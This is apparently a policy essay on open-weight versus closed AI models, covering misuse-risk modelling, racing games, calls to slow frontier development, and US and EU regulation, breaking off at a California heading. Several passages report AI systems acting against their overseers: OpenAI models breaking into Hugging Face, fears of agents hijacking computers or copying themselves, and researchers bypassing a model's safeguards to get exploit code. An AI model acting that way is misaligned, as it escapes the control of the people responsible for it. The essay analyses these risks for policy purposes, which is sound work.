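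Commey also assumes that a group has either an adequate substitute or none, but real substitutes are often partial. GLM-5.3, for example, matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. A spy agency can make up for a weaker model with skilled staff, while a small charity can't. Partial substitutes may therefore help sophisticated attackers sooner than they help defenders.

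The least certain input is the cost of not being able to recall published weights. Commey measures how well off society is under each policy in invented units, where a higher number is better. From the score for safeguarded open weights, Commey subtracts 0.38 for this cost, and from the score for minimally restricted weights, 0.52. Neither number comes from data. The main example gives these results:

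| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Defender-first window of 1.72 years | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 |

If the irreversible loss from releasing safeguarded weights were 0.73 instead of 0.38, immediate release would do no better than controlled access. The window's narrow lead over immediate release also depends on that loss, because Commey gives later losses less weight than earlier ones. Postponing the irreversible loss by 1.72 years improves the window's score by about 0.17, nearly four times its lead. The lead therefore deserves little weight if a permanent loss is just as bad in two years as it is today.

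### Why the model doesn't by itself favour release

Release gives defenders 0.50 units of capability, sophisticated attackers 0.39, and opportunistic attackers nearly a full unit. Suppose a unit prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in sophisticated attackers' hands. Release then has a net benefit of 0.11 before counting the opportunistic attackers. If a unit in their hands does more than about a ninth as much harm as in sophisticated attackers' hands, release does more harm than good, even if it causes no irreversible harm.

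The estimate of a ninth might be too high or too low. Opportunists have less skill and choose easier targets, but there are many more of them, and Commey points out that nobody has measured how much harm they would add. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute, either. The lag between closed and open models is only a rough guide to that time, because some attackers can find a substitute in other ways and others can't run a large open model when it is released.

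Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights came out best in 44% of them, a defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18% and minimally restricted weights in 7%. These shares depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges of values, controlled access was best in 32% of cases and safeguarded weights in 33%. Controlled access did much better when opportunistic misuse was severe, and much worse when open access brought large benefits of other kinds, such as privacy and competition.

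The case for release is stronger when the most worrying attacker already has a substitute. If a foreign government has built an equivalent model, withholding an American one won't weaken that government, but it may deprive American hospitals and utilities of a useful tool. Withholding the model may still be useful, because it can stop opportunists.

Commey's results also give developers a reason to include safeguards even if experts can remove them. Refusals that a spy agency could remove in an afternoon may still stop a teenager. Commey assumes that such safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make defensive work 13% less effective. The 62% figure may be too high, because many people download "uncensored" copies of open models.

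### Who controls the strongest models?

Even if holding models back reduces misuse, it leaves a few companies in charge of a powerful technology. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do, while people who have a model's weights can decide that for themselves. That matters more as people come to rely on AI for news, education and legal help. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall reports that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems. Stoica thinks that restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable models from attackers elsewhere.

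Companies also benefit commercially from withholding models, whether or not it improves security. Commey notes that controlled access protects a developer's income, its hold over customers, and its data about how they use the model. A company could sincerely believe its model is too dangerous to publish and still withhold it longer than would be best for everyone else.

Relying on a few suppliers is also risky, because a single fault can affect thousands of products. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that exploited flaws in widely used processors and put much of the world's computing at risk. Open models may reduce the danger because businesses can adapt them in different ways. But a popular open model's faults also carry over to the products built on it, so publishing weights more reliably frees users from depending on one company than from depending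 on one model.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself give power to everyone. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which rules out most small organisations unless they pay a host. Publishing such a model mostly spreads power from a few developers to governments, universities and other large companies. It also doesn't increase the small number of firms that make advanced chips.

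Spreading a powerful tool doesn't always help the weaker side for long. Commey gives the example of cheap drones in Ukraine, which at first helped Ukrainian forces against a larger, better-equipped army. Then both sides adopted them, and each needed expensive defences. Weights are much easier to copy than drones, so an advantage from an open model could disappear faster.

Concern about concentrated power is a strong argument against keeping the best models closed permanently. It is a much weaker argument against keeping them closed for a few months, because that doesn't give a company lasting control unless a few months' lead becomes enough to stay ahead for good.

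### Could people lose control of a published model?

An AI system might also cause harm by pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Tse and colleagues left this risk, known as loss of control, out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. They said they would add it if such evidence appeared. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, has an interest in that conclusion, but the public record so far is consistent with it.

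The most serious known incident, July's break-in at Hugging Face, involved a model that OpenAI had never released. Withholding a model from the public doesn't stop it from causing harm while its developer is testing it.

But OpenAI could switch that model off, which it couldn't have done if it had published the weights. A sufficiently capable open model might even be able to copy itself to other machines. That danger is speculative for today's open models. The lack of evidence for it is little reassurance about stronger models, though, because most models so far have been too weak to cause such a problem.

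Independent researchers can look for hidden aims in an open model, but a developer could get much of that benefit by giving them access before it publishes the model, while it can still decide not to.

### Why biology is different from hacking

When a model finds a flaw in a program, the maintainers can fix it. Copying the fix costs almost nothing, and automatic updates can protect millions of people within days, so a few months of early access can be valuable. Some harm from hacking can't be undone, such as the loss of privacy when medical records are stolen, but each fix permanently removes one way for hackers to get in for everyone who installs it.

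Protecting people from a biological threat takes longer than patching software. Even if a model helps scientists design a vaccine, they still have to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. Suppose this takes five years on average. With attackers at Commey's rate of 0.95, a six-month window would succeed only 8% of the time, and an unlimited one only 17%. Those inputs are invented, but they show why a short head start is a poor answer to biological risk.

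| | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| How defenders can use the model | Finding and fixing the flaws that attackers would use | Developing tests, vaccines and treatments |
| Time needed to protect people | Days to years, depending on who maintains the software | Usually months or years |
| What attackers need besides the model | Some skill, computers and a target | Laboratory skill, materials and equipment |
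| Worst plausible outcome | Long failures of essential services | A pandemic |

Biological attackers face more practical obstacles, which may keep the marginal risk low for now. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people little more help with planning a biological attack than the internet did. They also suggested that information might not be the main barrier, since an attacker still has to make a virus work in a laboratory.

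Newer models have weakened that reassurance. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help for beginners. Anthropic did the same with Mythos 5 in 2026. This doesn't show that the models provide such help, and the trials have been small. But it would be reckless to wait for a real attack to settle the question, because one could cause a pandemic.

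Society can make some biological attacks harder without waiting for a vaccine. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus. This blocks a physical step that an AI model can't do for the attacker. But Bengio and colleagues found little evidence about how well most such protections would work against attackers who use AI.

The contrast is a problem for developers because the same weights can contain both skills. Commey analyses one capability at a time, but a company that publishes a model after giving defenders six months to fix software also publishes any information about biological viruses the model contains. A delay long enough for browser makers to fix their software may do nothing for public health. The developer therefore has to plan around the model's most dangerous skill, even if few people want the model for it.

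Removing dangerous biology from the training data has worked in small models and could make the choice easier. If it also works in models as large as Kimi K3, a developer could leave out the most dangerous biology, give defenders a head start on the software flaws, and then publish the weights. Until someone shows that it does, models that could substantially help with biological weapons should stay closed.

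## Does each track speed the other up, and could the leaders slow down?

Open and closed developers push each other to move faster. Open developers learn from closed models what is possible, and some may train on those models' answers. Open models limit how much closed developers can charge and how long they stay ahead. In September 2026 the heads of the largest closed labs said they wanted to slow down together. If they did so with a four-month lead and open developers carried on, the slowdown might provide only four extra months. It would provide much more time if open developers rely heavily on copying closed models.

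### What open developers take from closed ones

A closed release shows that something can be done. Once Anthropic had built a model that could write browser exploits, other developers knew that training for the same skill was worth the money. Rivals can also try the product, read what the company publishes about it and hire people who worked on it.

Distillation goes further. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model may have needed a huge amount of trial and error to learn how to solve a problem, but another model can learn from its worked solution, which fits on a page. Google does this with its own models, but a rival that does it with Claude breaks Anthropic's terms of service.

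Anthropic and the White House have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) quotes a White House memorandum of 23 April about "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns". According to the memorandum, the distilled models don't match the originals but can seem comparable on some benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost. US officials made a similar accusation against Moonshot in July.

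Lebovic thinks this description of the copies stopped being accurate in early 2026. Critics had accused Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.1 from Claude Opus 4.6, and Alibaba of doing the same for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Lebovic gave the models ten hacking tasks based on real flaws that weren't public, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Both Chinese models did better than Opus 4.6, though the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1.

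A model trained only to imitate another would rarely surpass it, so if the accusations are right, Z.ai and Alibaba must have added a good deal of their own work. But Lebovic's test had only ten tasks, and they may have happened to suit the Chinese models. AISI later tested the newer GLM-5.2 on 70 tasks and found it only about level with Opus 4.6.

Closed developers can make their models harder to copy by banning accounts that send suspicious patterns of requests, limiting how much each customer can ask, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. But someone copying a model can spread their questions over many accounts or buy access through a middleman. Restricting a model to a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes copying much harder but gives up most of the possible sales.

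Distillation probably shortens the lag somewhat, but it is hard to tell from outside by how much, because open developers rarely publish their training data. Open models lag further on private benchmarks than on public ones. This could be because copied models look better on selected tests, as the White House claims, or because developers trained their models towards public tests, without any copying. Z.ai attributes GLM-5.3's gains in hacking to more practice on the same base model, which is evidence of independent progress.

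### What closed developers take from open ones

Closed developers can read open developers' papers and inspect their models without publishing anything in return. If DeepSeek finds a cheaper way to train a model, Anthropic and OpenAI can use it too, and they have more chips to train with.

Each month of testing also costs a closed developer more when open models are close behind. But if free models will soon wipe out most of the profit from being first, companies have less reason to spend billions on getting there. Researchers have used game theory to work out when such pressures lead to recklessness or restraint.

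### When precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

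A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To win, the second team has to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can keep adding precautions until those two payoffs are equal, which gives:

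leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.5. If the second team halves the lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%.

The average risk also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The next table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
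|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge makes things worse here because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support, since players' risk-taking seemed to depend on their position in the race and their opponent's behaviour. But these findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, simplified game in which players endangered only themselves.

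Applied to the two tracks, the 2013 model predicts that strong open rivals make closed leaders less careful. This result depends on a single prize going to whoever is first, and on the second team being able to win it by dropping precautions. These conditions fit two closed labs a few weeks apart better than they fit Anthropic and Moonshot, since Moonshot probably couldn't make up three months just by skipping tests. So a closed developer's caution may depend most on its lead over the next closed developer.

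### When teams choose whether to publish

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, let teams choose openness instead of safety. There are no disasters in their game. Each team wants to be as far as possible ahead of its best rival, or as little as possible behind:

position = own progress + gain from opening its own model + gains from rivals' open models

payoff = position − best rival's position

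A team that publishes gets bug fixes, improvements and a better reputation among possible recruits, but its rivals learn from its work. Suppose the leader is at 100 and the follower at 80. If the follower publishes, it gains 5 from outside help and the leader gains 2 from reading the work, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 17 and the follower has reason to publish. If the leader publishes, it gains the same 5, but the follower gains 10 because the leader has more to teach, so the gap shrinks to 15 and the leader has reason not to publish.

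This prediction fits the situation in 2026, when most of the strongest models were closed and trailing companies published theirs. It also implies that an open developer will stop publishing its best work if it takes the lead. The prediction assumes that teams care only about their relative position, but a chip seller like Nvidia has other reasons to publish. It also assumes that teams know what each side would gain from a release, and that this gain doesn't depend on what else is open.

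Together, the two games suggest a loop that neither paper tests. Trailing teams publish because it brings them closer to the leader, and a leader with closer rivals has less room to take precautions.

### When rivals can watch and respond

In both of those games, each team makes a single choice. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily and independently of them. The firms face no danger as long as the more capable one stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

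Starting level with safety research, the firms do at least as well by both keeping pace with it as by both racing if:

disaster rate when racing ≥ (1 − *g*) × profit growth when racing

Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the firms should prefer restraint once racing carries a disaster rate equivalent to 10% a year. They may still race, because each firm gains by getting ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, they can't race permanently, but restraint can last even without government involvement. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

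Even in the restrained outcome, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up. Restraint is also harder if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival reacts. This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. Their teams can respond to what they learn only by taking risks, whereas these firms can reward a rival's restraint with their own. AI companies behave more like these firms, which supports letting outsiders see what the labs have built internally.

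Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds things up. In Gan's scenario, three labs racing at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A lab accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the danger by enough, and this hurdle has three parts:

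| Reason for a lab to hurry | Addition to the hurdle, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profits are worth more if they come sooner | 0.25 |
| Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates | 0.50 |
| An earlier finish improves its chance of beating the others | 7.5 |

If one rule bound all three labs, only the first reason would remain. The labs would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If only one lab slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power and the risk would fall to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves.

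These figures come from an assumed scenario, so their exact sizes deserve little weight. Under the common rule, for instance, labs spend 0.06% of their computing power on making models more capable, so that work nearly stops. If Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but the contest for first place explains less of the difference.

### The call to pace the frontier

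On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a more capable group of AI agents could have turned that break-in into a catastrophe, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

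Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Today's models are good subjects for that research, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

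Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to what its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors may be illegal. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he added an outline for legislation, which includes a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

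Other leaders quickly agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we need to pace the frontier" and matched the commitment on evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh also list as supporters Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk, and more than 1,300 computer scientists who asked the US government to back international work on the tools needed. But *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some tech leaders resented the suggestion that their companies couldn't ensure safety by themselves.

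The first step has progressed the most. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations can publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

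Public releases show little sign of a slowdown so far. OpenAI's run of six releases in eight weeks began ten days after Altman's statement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September, calls for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. Gan's model suggests audits alone would have a modest effect. In the model, if every lab raised its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

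### Self-interest, enforcement and China

Karpf's complaint that the plan suits Anthropic is partly justified, because a slowdown would come when Anthropic was already at the front. Fudenberg and Koh mention other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies. But a proposal can benefit the company that makes it and still reduce the danger. The more useful test is whether the rules would stop Anthropic from doing something it wanted to do.

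Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would. Bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission have no such power. They may also hope to work for the company one day, especially if its staff earn far more than they do. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

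METR's record so far is better than that comparison suggests, since it published its criticism of Anthropic's risk report in October. Redactions may be a more immediate problem. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but it means rivals and the public have to trust METR's estimate.

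Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of racing ahead to set a good example. He argues that this encourages others to copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices. He thinks those practices are still far from adequate and don't justify the added speed. He does support laws that would slow everyone down.

China is the hardest problem for the plan, because most of the strongest open developers are there and the second step leaves them out. Amodei wants the US to seek cooperation with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Whether that advantage is enough depends on how fast Chinese developers could progress without new American models to learn from.

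### How long would a slower leader stay ahead?

Suppose the closed leaders are four months ahead and drop to half speed, while their open followers keep going at the leaders' old pace. The followers then close the gap by half a month every month and catch up after eight months.

Now suppose half of the followers' progress comes from copying the leaders. That half slows down with the leaders, so the followers move at three-quarters of their old pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). The lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month and lasts for 16. In general:

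months until the lead is gone = lead ÷ [(1 − copied share) × (1 − leaders' speed)]

The leaders don't stand still in that time. Over the first eight months they still make four months' progress, so the slowdown has delayed the most advanced models by four months. The leaders' speed cancels out of this delay:

extra time = lead ÷ (1 − copied share)

| Share of followers' progress that is copied | Months until the lead is gone, at half speed | Extra time bought |
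|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 months |
| 25% | 10.7 | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 16 | 8 months |
| 75% | 32 | 16 months |
| All | Never | No limit |

By the time the followers caught up, a complete stop would therefore have gained no more time than slowing to half speed, and it would have used up the lead sooner. With a four-month lead, gaining the extra year that Amodei hopes for would require two-thirds of the followers' progress to come from copying. Gaining two years would require five-sixths.

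The copied share in this calculation includes distillation and everything else followers learn from the leaders, such as which skills are worth training for. Nobody outside the companies can measure it well. Some Chinese models beat their supposed teachers on some tasks, which suggests that the share is well below 100%.

The calculation may also overestimate how long the lead would last, because followers could keep copying old models for a while. If they are working from what the leaders had four months ago, their copying won't slow until the fifth month. The lead would then last 12 months instead of 16.

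Blocking copying would do more to preserve the lead than slowing the work that followers copy. If half of the followers' progress comes from copying and the leaders could stop all of it, the followers would drop to half speed like the leaders, and the lead would stay at four months. In practice, followers would put more effort into their own research, and nobody can stop them from learning what a public product can do. Better defences against distillation would still make a slowdown by American companies last longer, and so would chip restrictions if they slow the followers' own research.

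### Making publication compulsory

On the day Amodei published his September essay, the software engineer Jake Gold replied with *An open letter to Dario* (2026), which proposes the opposite. Gold wants a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Under this law, Anthropic would have had to publish Fable's weights the day it launched. Companies could keep internal and research models private. Gold argues that the leading labs would help write any other regulation, because few others understand the details, and that only large companies could afford to comply as the rules accumulated.

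Gan's model provides an economic argument for something similar. If every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, so the prize for being first would no longer give them a reason to hurry. Each lab's research would also advance every lab equally, and each would have to weigh the whole danger against its own gain. In the model, the labs then slow down as much as they would under a common rule.

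Gold's law would fall well short of that. Gold says there is "nothing in it to game or dodge", but a lab could keep its best model internal, use it to build the next one and sell only the model's output, roughly as Anthropic does with Claude Security. Gan accepts that private research would bring back some of the incentive to race, and that the theoretical model leaves out foreign rivals, who would get every published advance for free.

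The law would also give attackers the strongest public models on the first day, with no enforceable safeguards. Lawmakers could instead require publication after, say, six months to give defenders time to prepare. But the delay would also give the developer a head start on selling the model, which would restore part of the reward for racing.

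## How do governments treat the two tracks?

In 2026 the US government began reviewing the strongest closed American models before release, but reportedly decided to exclude open-weight models. The EU and California treat the two tracks almost the same once a model is large enough. China regulates public AI services closely but has no separate rule for publishing weights. No government has a good way to control a powerful open-weight model that developers in another country have already published.

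### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies secretly test how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

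Under the executive order, a developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. All this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to require a licence for developing or publishing models. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes a White House post saying that overseeing models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

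The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of essential services can work together to find software flaws and distribute patches. Other agencies must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. A shortage of people to check and fix flaws held back Project Glasswing, and these measures could ease that shortage. They help whether attackers use open or closed models.

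### Anthropic's models go offline

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

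The government acted after it learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to at least eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. So the order took away a hosted model over an ability that people could easily get from other models.

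Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government's case for a total shutdown looks weak in hindsight. The government had a better case for acting quickly, because an official who hears about a bypass in a very widely used model can't know on the first day how far it goes, and a company can switch a hosted model back on later. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which strongly criticises the administration's approach, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

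On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as "without precedent" a worldwide licence requirement that covers every foreign person and rests on the grounds the department gave. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The order gave foreign businesses another reason to prefer open models, whatever the courts decide.

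### From voluntary testing to something like a licence

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but gave it only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch about 12 days later. In July, CNBC reported that officials were deciding which companies got early access to the strongest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC story.

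The administration finished its testing framework in early August but didn't publish it. Citing three unnamed sources, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework focuses on the best products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models are exempt, apparently wherever they come from. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November.

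The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only", because any company that refuses a request knows what happened to Anthropic. It also worries that secret rules let a president reward friends. For example, an administration could give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other. The group wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, including open ones, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law, and Amodei's November proposals would grant that power.

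There are reasonable arguments for exempting open models. These models were weaker than the best closed models in August, and the administration has encouraged open development since its AI Action Plan of July 2025. A Chinese company also has little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model.

But the exemption depends on how a company releases a model, not on what the model can do. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which in Anthropic's tests wrote working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, the model that had prompted the executive order.

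### What could Washington do about Chinese models?

US officials have considered restricting Chinese models several times without settling on a policy. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). Kimi K3 revived the debate in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials considering procurement limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Hess's *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026) reports that officials were still considering a ban in late August, despite objections from Nvidia and others.

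People who want restrictions worry about more than misuse. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that in a CAISI test, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Other faults come from training, so they remain even when Americans run their own copy. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a subject politically sensitive in China. The essay also accuses Chinese developers of smuggling chips and distilling American models.

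On 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, 25 companies signed Nvidia's letter defending open weights. They argued that the US needs strong open models of its own. Many American businesses and researchers depend on open weights, and broad restrictions would hurt them as well as Chinese developers. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* criticizes the letter for not mentioning China, although Chinese models were the reason for the debate.

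Any ban would have trouble with copies that people already have. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, describes a ban as nearly impossible to enforce once the weights are available for download. The other measures under discussion have narrower effects:

| Measure | What it could limit | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | American exports to the developer, such as chips | Americans downloading the developer's weights |
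| Ban on hosting by American companies | Easy paid access in the US | Private copies and foreign hosts |
| Procurement limits | Use by government agencies and their suppliers | Use by everyone else |
| Security warnings | Use by cautious businesses | Deliberate misuse |
| Limits on chips and remote computing | Training of future models | Models that developers have already published |

Putting a developer on the US Entity List may slow its next model by making chips harder to get, but people can still download its current one. Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face, an American company, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate July's break-in.

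The first four measures would mostly change what law-abiding Americans do, since a procurement rule won't stop a criminal from running Kimi K3. Restrictions might protect businesses from hidden faults and help American developers win customers, but they would do little to stop attacks that use Chinese models. They could also take useful tools away from defenders, which is one reason *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) opposes an outright ban.

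The US government also lacks a clear legal tool. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, point out that a January 2025 rule would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published weights. The government dropped the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Courts haven't settled whether the US Constitution protects weights as a form of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing system should take that question into account.

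Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is the most obvious chokepoint. In November the administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to WDBO's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If Chinese companies can't easily get around them, the rules could make future open models lag further behind without restricting any published weights.

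### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives open-source developers a limited exemption. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most also have to write technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Open-source developers don't have to write these documents or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

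To qualify, a developer has to publish the model's weights and basic information about its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that demand a separate commercial agreement for some uses. Kimi K3 probably doesn't qualify, because large hosts need Moonshot's permission.

The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is:

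training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the EU's threshold, although V3 was the basis for R1. A threshold based on calculations can thus miss an efficient model. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

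Developers of systemic-risk models have the same duties whether the models are open or closed. They must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. An open developer can do the testing but will struggle with the other duties, because it can't monitor or fix downloaded copies. For the same reason, a Commission order to withdraw or recall an open model would only partly work.

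These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the Act did not change these dates.

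Supporters of the exemption argue that an open model already gives outsiders much of the information the documents would contain, and that small research groups can't afford a compliance department. The exemption makes sense for small models, but so does ending it for the most capable ones, because the burden then depends on the risk.

### California

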